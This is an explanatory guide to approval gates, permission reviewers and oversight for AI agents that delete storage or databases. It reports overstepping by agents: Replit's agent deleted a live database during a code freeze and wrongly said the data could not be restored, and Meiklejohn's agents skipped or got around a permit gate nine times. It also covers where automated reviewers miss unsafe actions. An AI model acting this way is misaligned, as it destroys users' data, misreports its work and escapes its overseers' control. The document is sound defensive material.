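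If the team can't make deletions reversible, it can review only the riskiest ones. Suppose that warning signs in the register, such as a missing owner or a name suggesting tax records, flag 20 of the 200 volumes, and that those 20 account for 80% of the errors. If a reviewer looks at only those and catches half their errors, the nightly total comes to $6,100. Reviewing everything brings it to $6,000 but takes ten hours instead of one. Selective review may well turn out better, because few people would still be reading carefully in the tenth hour.

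The formula works best for losses that a company can absorb many times. A small firm that would close if it lost its customer database should put deleting it under "never", even if the formula gives a low average loss. L should also include losses to other people, such as the rental firms and their renters in the PocketOS case.

### Why fixed rules should decide the class

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of AWS's guidance on AI agents, recommends leaving the final decision to fixed rules and treating a language model's assessment of each request's risk as optional input. A model would probably catch things that the rules miss, but if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, that text can mislead both. For example, someone could label a volume "temporary, safe to remove, low risk", and the model might rate its deletion as low risk. A fixed rule that checks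 whether the volume belongs to the production account is unaffected by the label.

One way to combine the two is to let the model move an action into a stricter class but never a looser one. At worst, a malicious label could then cause an unnecessary review.

Evidence also suggests that agents pay too little attention to risk even when nobody is trying to trick them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents routine operations tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or on shared production. Mentioning production barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object, went further than the task required, or both. The most common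 reason for picking the wrong object was a vague reference such as "the old one". A fixed rule can help by sending any request that matches more than one target back to the person who made it.

Pochampally found that models were more sensitive to whether an action could be undone. In pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in this respect, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it for good, the ten models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act on the irreversible version. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Every model asked for approval less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

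Written rules made a large difference. When a policy stated what needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested applied it with 97% to 100% accuracy. That is a good reason to give the agent a copy of the class table. But the policy cases were short and artificial, so they don't show that the agent will follow the table in the middle of a long job. The software that carries out the actions therefore still has to enforce the classes.

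### Standing permissions

By default, AWS lets an agent read freely but requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. Approving the same harmless change every night quickly becomes a formality, so AWS also allows "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it need no further approval. For example, the storage team might let the agent delete up to 50 volumes a night from the test account if they are labelled "build-cache" and have been idle for 30 days.

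The reviewer then has to judge a series of actions before anyone has proposed them. AWS therefore wants each permission tied to a specific command, resource or form of request, with a record of who granted it and a way to revoke it. Higher-risk actions should either be ineligible for such permission or require regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against granting a wildcard, such as permission for all future deletions, because it removes human oversight from that whole type of action. The PocketOS token was effectively a wildcard, although nobody knew they had granted one.

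A narrow permission can still become outdated. If a developer starts keeping test results on a volume labelled "build-cache", the pattern still matches but the reviewer's reasoning no longer holds. An expiry date limits how long an outdated permission can remain in force. The team can also suspend standing permissions during an incident or after a failed backup, for the same reasons it would move an action into a stricter class.

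### How well agents judge their own chances

The weak point of the escalation rule is its confidence threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) calculate what it should be. If the person always gets the answer right, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from a wrong action. If escalating costs $5, the threshold is 99.99% for a permanent deletion with a loss of $50,000, and 97.5% for a reversible deletion with a loss of $200.

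The storage-cleanup agent is right 99.9% of the time, so to make permanent deletions alone, it would have to identify those where its error rate is a tenth of its usual rate. Testing whether it can do that would take tens of thousands of deletions. Published evidence suggests that agents have trouble with much coarser distinctions.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model how likely its solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100% whether or not the solution worked, so escalating only the solutions it rated below 90% would have caught few of its failures. Telling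 the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points but did not eliminate it.

Newer and smaller models also overestimate their success, to different degrees. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, overestimated by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated by 22 to 41 points.

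Models seem to have less trouble using these estimates than making them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of escalating, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations. It made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and about 84% of the time when it had to estimate this itself. A team can therefore help by giving the agent a measured error rate for each type of action, or by making the comparison in ordinary code.

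Without such help, models differ widely in when they escalate. In tests that did not specify costs, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to act as to escalate. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two other models would mostly have escalated even at 100% accuracy. A team that switches models may therefore unintentionally change how often its agent escalates.

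Confidence can still be useful for ranking actions, depending on when it is measured. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a successful attempt at a web research task had a higher confidence score than a failed one (guessing would give 50%). The figure was 85% when the agent had finished but no more than 60% at the halfway point. Agents often switch between lines of search, so their confidence midway may concern an approach they later drop. This suggests that the storage-cleanup agent should finish investigating a volume and state its confidence just before deleting it. But on the programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, which are closer to production work, confidence in finished solutions scored only 51% to 58% on the same measure.

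Training may improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence scores that matched the eventual outcome of tasks in a simulated household. The average gap between its stated confidence and actual success rate fell from 42 points to under 12. The model learned to recognise tasks it would probably fail, but still had difficulty distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. A storage agent trained this way might learn that deleting archives is generally risky but fail to recognise when it is about to delete one by mistake.

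For now, the safest use of a confidence score is to make the agent ask more often. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats these scores as useful for ranking but not as probabilities, unless somebody recalibrates them against real results. A reviewer with one hour for 200 deletions could start with the ones the agent is least sure about and those the fixed rules flagged. A permanent deletion should stay under "ask first" even if the agent reports 100% confidence.

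## Building an approval gate the agent cannot skip

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised reviewer allows it. The storage-cleanup agent needs one for every permanent deletion. The easiest approach is to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "never delete a volume without approval", but an agent that overlooks or misreads this line can still delete the volume. With an enforced barrier, the agent cannot delete the volume until somebody approves. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) compares the instruction to a height-limit sign in a parking garage, which a driver can ignore, and the barrier to a steel bar hung at that height, which stops any vehicle that is too tall.

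### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the live database of an app Jason Lemkin was building, during a code freeze he had imposed. Replit is a service whose AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to Fortune, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The freeze existed only as words in the conversation. SaaStr writes that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The Stack cautions that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warnings were. Clearer warnings might have helped, but the agent would still have had access to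 the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring data, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases was the stronger measure. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy.

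Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. The agent therefore cannot destroy live data alone, but a user can still do so by approving changes carelessly. If the user fails to confirm that a column was renamed, for example, publishing drops the data in it. On the Core plan, users can also restore production to an earlier point within the past seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page.

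### From proposal to verified result

A gate takes each action through a sequence of states. In the table, a dry run simulates an action to show what it would change, and the executor is a separate program that carries out approved actions.

| State | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent's request and its reason | An exact command, or a rejection if a rule forbids the action |
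| Dry run | The exact command | A list of what the command would change |
| Pending | The command, the dry-run result and the evidence | A request to a reviewer, with a deadline |
| Approved, refused or expired | The reviewer's decision, or no answer by the deadline | An approval for one use, a refusal with a reason, or a block |
| Executed | A valid approval and a fresh check of the target | One attempt by the executor |
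| Verified | The state of the system after the attempt | Confirmation, or a halt and an alert if the result differs from what the reviewer approved |

The first step is to turn the agent's request into a command specific enough to review. Google does this with its actuation service, the control software between its agents and production. An agent chooses a tool from an approved list, and the service fills in the details and produces a concrete plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how the service then performs a compulsory dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way. It also makes the downgrades from L3 to L2, sending an engineer an approval request without relying on the agent to ask. Likewise, the storage team's gate could hold deletions after a failed backup even if the agent had not noticed the failure.

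Google requires every system its agents use to offer a dry run. Elsewhere, some dry-run options check only whether the caller has permission, so a reviewer learns nothing from them about the data at stake. A useful dry run for deleting a volume lists its size, any server still attached to it and any backups that would be deleted with it. The list of backups would have mattered at PocketOS, where the hosting company kept backups in the same volume as the data.

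### Approving one exact action

When a request becomes pending, the gate computes a hash of the command, a short string that changes if even one character of the command changes. The gate stores the hash with the approval, and just before execution the executor computes it again from the command it is about to send. If the two hashes differ, the executor refuses to send the command. Podala Narasimha recommends computing the hash from the tool and its arguments, so that nobody can reuse an approval for a different action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that provides similar protection. The system saves the complete call when it pauses the agent and later resumes from the saved copy, so the details cannot change during the wait.

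For a deletion, the hash should cover the volume's identifier, account and environment, because a name alone may not identify the volume. At PocketOS, the volume had the same name in staging and production. If a reviewer approves a list of 20 deletions, the hash should cover all 20 identifiers. If the reviewer removes one, the command has changed, so the gate must compute a new hash and repeat the dry run. The agent can compute hashes too, so the gate must also store approvals in a record the agent cannot write to.

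If the payments team starts using a volume an hour after somebody approves its deletion, the command and its hash stay the same, but the approval rests on outdated facts. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. An expiry time limits how old an approval can be, and a fresh check just before execution catches changes within that period. For a volume, the executor would check that nobody has written to it or attached it to a server since the review.

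An approval should also work only once. In *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company switches providers, an approved action allows one specific request to be sent at most once, and the software checks the approval again immediately before sending. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a permit is used up even if the action fails. A call that appears to fail may still have taken effect. For example, a payment can go through while the reply gets lost, and an automatic retry would then pay twice.

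### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

These checks achieve little if the agent can delete a volume directly. The executor should therefore hold the only credentials that permit deletion, so that the agent can only submit requests. Podala Narasimha bases his Kubernetes design on the principle that "the model is not a security boundary", meaning that every control must hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent. In his design, the agent has no network route to the interface that controls the servers, and separate rules at that interface still apply if a credential leaks.

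Before relying on a gate, the team has to search for other credentials the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so a gate covering only its official tools would not have prevented the deletion.

The executor should also fail closed, meaning it does not act if it cannot reach the gate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies this rule to every layer of enforcement. An action goes ahead only if each relevant layer confirms it, so an outage in one of them stops the action.

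### AWS's callback pattern

AWS Step Functions, a service for running multi-step workflows, can pause a workflow until a reviewer makes a decision. At the approval step, it generates a task token, a string that identifies the paused step, and passes it to an approval app. The app shows the request to a reviewer. Once the reviewer decides, the app returns the token by calling SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure, and the workflow either continues to the execution step or takes the refusal path. The app holds the credentials for these calls, so the reviewer does not need them. AWS advises teams to store the evidence before notifying the reviewer, and to show it in the app where the reviewer approves or denies the request.

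The task token identifies the paused step but does not describe the command, so the team still has to add the hash check. The executor should read the command from the workflow's stored data instead of asking the agent for it again.

According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, a step with no time limit waits until the workflow reaches its maximum duration of one year. With a limit of 600 seconds, the step fails with a timeout error when the time runs out. The team can route that error to a second reviewer or to a fallback, which is normally to block the action. Blocking suits the storage-cleanup agent, because keeping an ordinary volume for another day costs less than a dollar and deleting the wrong one costs $50,000. Blocking is less clearly right when a disk is about to fill up and stop a service, so the team should choose a safer fallback for such cases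 in advance, such as enlarging the disk.

AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* gives a small working example with a one-hour limit. It emails the reviewer links to approve or reject. The email contains little else besides the name of the workflow run, so a reviewer couldn't judge a deletion from it. The links also work without a login, and the recorded result gives the configured email address no matter who clicked. These shortcuts are reasonable for a tutorial, but a team using the example in production needs to add a login and the information a reviewer needs to judge the action.

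### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs to see the exact change, the reason for it, the evidence, the predicted effect and how to undo it if it goes wrong. An agent can explain its reasons at length without making them any easier to check. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) suggests starting from the claims that matter and asking what could disprove each one. If the agent claims that a volume is unused, the reviewer can test that against a traffic graph from the monitoring system instead of relying on more explanation from the agent.

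Here is a complete record for one deletion by the storage-cleanup agent.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Permanently delete volume vol-7c21 ("render-scratch-4") in the production account | Gate, from the agent's request |
| Reason | Idle for 14 months, and the project has closed | Agent |
| Evidence | Traffic graph for the past 14 months, ownership record, ticket closing the project, names of the ten largest files | Gate, from the original systems |
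| Predicted effect | Removes 100 GB; no server attached, no other volume affected; saves $8 a month | Gate, from the dry run |
| Way back | None: the last backup expired in March | Gate, from the backup system |
| Hash | 9f3a…c41e | Gate |
| Facts to recheck | No new writes, no attached server, same owner | Gate |
| Reviewer and deadline | Head of the graphics team, by 17:00; if there is no answer, keep the volume | Gate, from the ownership record |
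| Decision | Approved at 10:42, valid for one hour and one use | Reviewer |
| Execution | Hash and facts matched at 10:43; one deletion request sent | Executor |
| Verification | Volume gone at 10:45; no other volume changed; no new errors by 11:00 | Monitoring software |

The agent writes only the reason for the action in the approval request. The gate fetches the evidence itself, because an agent that has misunderstood a volume may also describe it wrongly. The gate also checks for itself whether the action can be undone. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. An agent could just as easily tell a reviewer that a deletion is recoverable when it is not.

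Many of the entries for the volume named "for-margaret", the accountant's archive, would look just as harmless. It too has been idle for 14 months, and it has a listed owner. The file names are probably the reviewer's best chance of spotting the mistake, since a scratch disk would not normally contain "2024-tax-return.pdf". A tired reviewer may not read that far, so the gate should put such names at the top.

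The reviewer may also want to approve only part of a request. Tallam's design lets the reviewer narrow an action, modify it or defer it until some condition holds. For instance, the head of the graphics team could ask for a new backup first. The new backup would change the facts behind the request, so the gate should then prepare a new record.

### Checking what the action did

The verified state exists because a command can report success and still have effects that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues describe a database in which marking an invoice as paid triggers an automatic rule that creates a notification. The reviewer approved only the payment status, but the command's response doesn't show the notification.

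EffectMatch, software developed by Zhang and colleagues, makes the change provisionally where the database allows this, compares the result with what the application approved, and cancels everything if the two differ. If it cannot establish the full result, it does not count the action as a success. The researchers report that, on 206 business tasks, it let through every clean run and prevented all the incorrect changes they tested. They introduced those faults themselves, so the result is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

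The application or the person in charge of the task must define the approved result. If the agent both defined success and reported on it, comparing its report with the approved result would prove nothing.

Cloud providers generally cannot make a volume deletion provisional in this way, so the storage team can only check afterwards. Checking will not recover the first volume, but it can stop the agent from repeating the mistake on the next 199. Google's actuation service also checks whether an action has succeeded. AI Operator, the agent that responds to alerts, then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not.

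### Gates that did not control execution

Two practitioners published accounts in 2026 of gates that seemed sound as designed but had flaws in practice. One of them, Jarmak, had built an approval queue for decisions that only a person should make. An audit by Jarmak found that some components were missing, so scripts could run without waiting for approval. The system also did not ensure that the command it ran was the one the reviewer had seen. Another of Jarmak's gates required proof of a fault before an agent could change any code, but it stopped enforcing this when a program it depended on was missing.

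The design fault in both systems was that execution did not depend on a valid approval. The system could record a click while the action ran regardless of it. A gate that fails this way looks the same as a working one until something goes wrong. If the executor refuses every action that lacks a matching approval, a broken gate stops the work and somebody soon reports it.

Jarmak judges a gate by four conditions from an academic framework for human oversight. The reviewer must have the power to stop the action, access to the relevant facts before it takes effect, enough freedom and time to say no, and a genuine intention to check the risk. The approval queue failed the first condition because it didn't give the reviewer the power to stop the action.

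Meiklejohn's gate checked code changes to a live-music app. Each change needed a permit file that stated its scope and risk and linked to test results. At first, much of the system consisted of written rules and scripts that somebody had to install, and AI agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times. Claude wrote most of the fixes and Meiklejohn approved them, but many only added more text or another optional script. One fix locked everybody out because each attempt to submit a change altered a file, which made the gate reject the attempt.

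When the gate finally worked as designed, it approved a change that left every page of the app blank during a concert. All the paperwork was correct, but the tests had covered only the loading screen. Meiklejohn had solved the enforcement problem, but the gate still checked the wrong thing. A gate for storage cleanup would have the same flaw if it required a traffic graph for every volume but accepted the graph of a different one.

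These are two people's accounts of their own systems, so they cannot show how common such failures are. But both authors knew the difference between a rule and a barrier before they built their gates, and Meiklejohn had recently published an article about it.

### The cost in speed

Approval gates slow work down, and Podala Narasimha lists delay among their drawbacks, along with reviewer fatigue. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for people, since Tallam measured automated policy decisions in single-digit microseconds.

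An agent can keep working while it waits for an approval. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a reference number for the pending request, continues with other tasks and gets a message when the reviewer decides. The storage-cleanup agent could investigate the other 199 volumes in the meantime. Even keeping all 200 for another day would cost only about $53 at $8 a month each, compared with an expected loss of $10,000 a night from deleting them without review.

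During an outage, delay can cost far more than the review itself. A team can include this by adding the cost of delay, d, to the earlier formula. Review is then worthwhile only when

p × L × r > c + d

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and getting an approval takes ten minutes, so d is $10,000. An agent wants to return the service to its previous version. There is a 1% chance that this is the wrong move, in which case it would cost $50,000. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $500 on average. If the team has tested the procedure, it should probably let the agent make that change alone.

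During the concert, reverting the faulty change through the gate would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and rolled back three releases directly through the hosting company. The gate handled a return to a working version like any new change, although the two carry different risks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when a team releases changes in quick succession, rolling back can also remove recent bug fixes and security patches.

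For unforeseen emergencies, the team needs an exception that a named person can invoke and the agent cannot. Jarmak wants each use to leave a record of who was responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and any follow-up required. Without this record, people will start using the exception whenever they are in a hurry. Cleaning up unused storage is almost never urgent, so if the storage team needs the exception every week, its deadlines or its choice of reviewers are probably wrong.

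## Whether approvers catch dangerous actions, and when software should review instead

A reviewer can approve a deletion without reading the record, so the value of an approval gate depends on the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch. For the storage-cleanup agent, where a reviewer has three minutes and all the evidence, a $5 review pays for itself only if reviewers catch more than 10% of wrong actions. In the largest experiment on the question, people did only slightly better than that.

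### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user before it runs a command or, in auto mode, leave the decision to an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

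The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Some of those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, although fatigue seems the more obvious explanation.

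These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they matched the categories auto mode is designed to block. It also does not say how many harmless commands either side blocked during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

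These objections cast doubt on the exact figures more than on the direction of the result, because only a very large distortion could produce a gap of 75 percentage points. But auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, as the programmer Simon Willison points out.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the 13.6% catch rate. The recommendation makes sense if an engineer reads a few important changes more carefully than a tester who clicks through dozens of routine prompts, but the study did not test that.

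### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the commands are probably harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some may simply want a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions. It does show that users are willing to push back when a request gives them something to consider. The storage team could therefore send each data owner one short list with reasons instead of a separate prompt for every volume.

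Users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

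*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A storage team should therefore be wary of granting standing permission for a type of request just because reviewers approved the last hundred.

There is some evidence that reviewers change over months as well as within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

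Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the drop in comments, but they did not measure code quality directly. They cannot rule out that the agents improved, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation without looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less closely. Their reliance on it also depended on their workload and their trust in the system. The reduced monitoring fits Bainbridge's argument that people find it hard to keep watching when very little goes wrong.

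In their own experiment, 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" would therefore add little protection.

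Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time would have gone into the fix itself. Skill also seemed to matter. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For storage cleanup, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the data, even if they have never used an agent.

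Participants were also more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, it is a problem for storage cleanup, where a reviewer would typically see hundreds of correct deletions between two wrong ones.

The closest independent experiment to Anthropic's gives a much higher human catch rate. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

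The task was probably easier than Anthropic's because more than a third of the actions were overreach, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session ended after 18 prompts.

Yan also tested software and people together. A model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached, but participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Participants may have wanted some of these actions, since many people would welcome an assistant that calls the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, software that refers doubtful actions to a person is of limited use if the person approves them too easily.

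### How auto mode reviews a command

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. First, fixed rules allow certain actions without further review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project folder. Users can add their own narrow rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.

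Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a language model that works separately from the agent. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. If the action is blocked, the agent is told why and can try a safer approach, but repeated refusals halt it.

The second look makes auto mode much less disruptive, but also less strict. In March 2026, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. With the second look, auto mode blocked 0.4%. But in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached while trying to help, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be from about 10% to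 30%.

A storage team building its own reviewer might prefer the stricter version. If the quick filter performed the same way on volume deletions, it would wrongly hold about 17 of the 200 each night, and keeping those volumes for another day would cost only a few dollars.

The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad command, or the results from the agent's tools, which could contain hostile text that an attacker planted in a file or web page. The drawback is that if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot check whether the agent found that identifier in a search or invented it.

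In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged how far the user's consent extended. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user never agreed to that. In other cases, the model treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. An instruction to "tidy up the old volumes" also leaves the extent of consent unclear, because it does not specify which volumes the agent may delete.

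Anthropic later strengthened auto mode, and its overall miss rate in adversarial tests fell from 12% to 7%. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures depend on a model's grading of the harm, and users chose their own modes, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

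### Cursor's and OpenAI's reviewers

Cursor, the code editor whose agent deleted the PocketOS database, has a similar feature called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that fixed rules and a sandbox (an isolated area where commands can do little damage) handle most actions, and a small, fast model reviews the rest. Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, this model can open project files, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it.

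Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find another approach by itself, and only about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak mention that some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the improvement is hard to judge because the 7% is a share of chats, not actions. They also don't report what share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks. Fewer interruptions probably reduce approval fatigue, but they don't show that the reviewer catches dangerous actions, since approving everything would also eliminate interruptions.

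OpenAI does publish a catch rate for the equivalent feature in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the software reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. This is close to auto mode's 89%, but each company chose its own test cases. The reviewer approves around 99% of the real requests it receives, and Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. OpenAI warns that the reviewer is not a security guarantee and that people have misled it into approving commands.

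### When the command looks harmless

Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous. The storage-cleanup agent's mistakes would be harder to recognise, because a request to delete the wrong volume differs from a correct one only in the identifier. Independent tests suggest that automated reviewers do much worse in this situation.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent sometimes edited a file inside the project instead of running a command, so the reviewing model never saw the action. But the reviewing model missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did see. On deleting stale files, the task closest to storage cleanup, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions.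 These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same tasks. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission, Codex's missed 93%, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, and resubmitting them gave between 10 and 16 misses. Upgrading to a stronger model did not reliably help.

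The researchers then looked at why the reviewers failed. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer. A colleague on the same team might have known this rule, so this is another example of an implicit check.

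Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope made a large difference to decisions on the same actions.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

When the researchers reran the complete tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. Writing down the scope therefore helps both the agent and its reviewer. For storage cleanup, the stated scope might permit deleting only volumes that belong to the graphics team, have been idle for at least 13 months and have no tax, audit or legal label.

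The reviewer also needs the facts to check a deletion against that sentence. In a separate comparison across nine models, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier searches cut them to 2%. A command that contains only "vol-7c21" does not show who owns the volume, so an automated reviewer needs the gate's ownership record as much as a person does.

Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so nothing was missing. A real team has to write its own and will leave things out. The sentence above would still allow the deletion of "for-margaret" if the ownership record wrongly assigned it to the graphics team.

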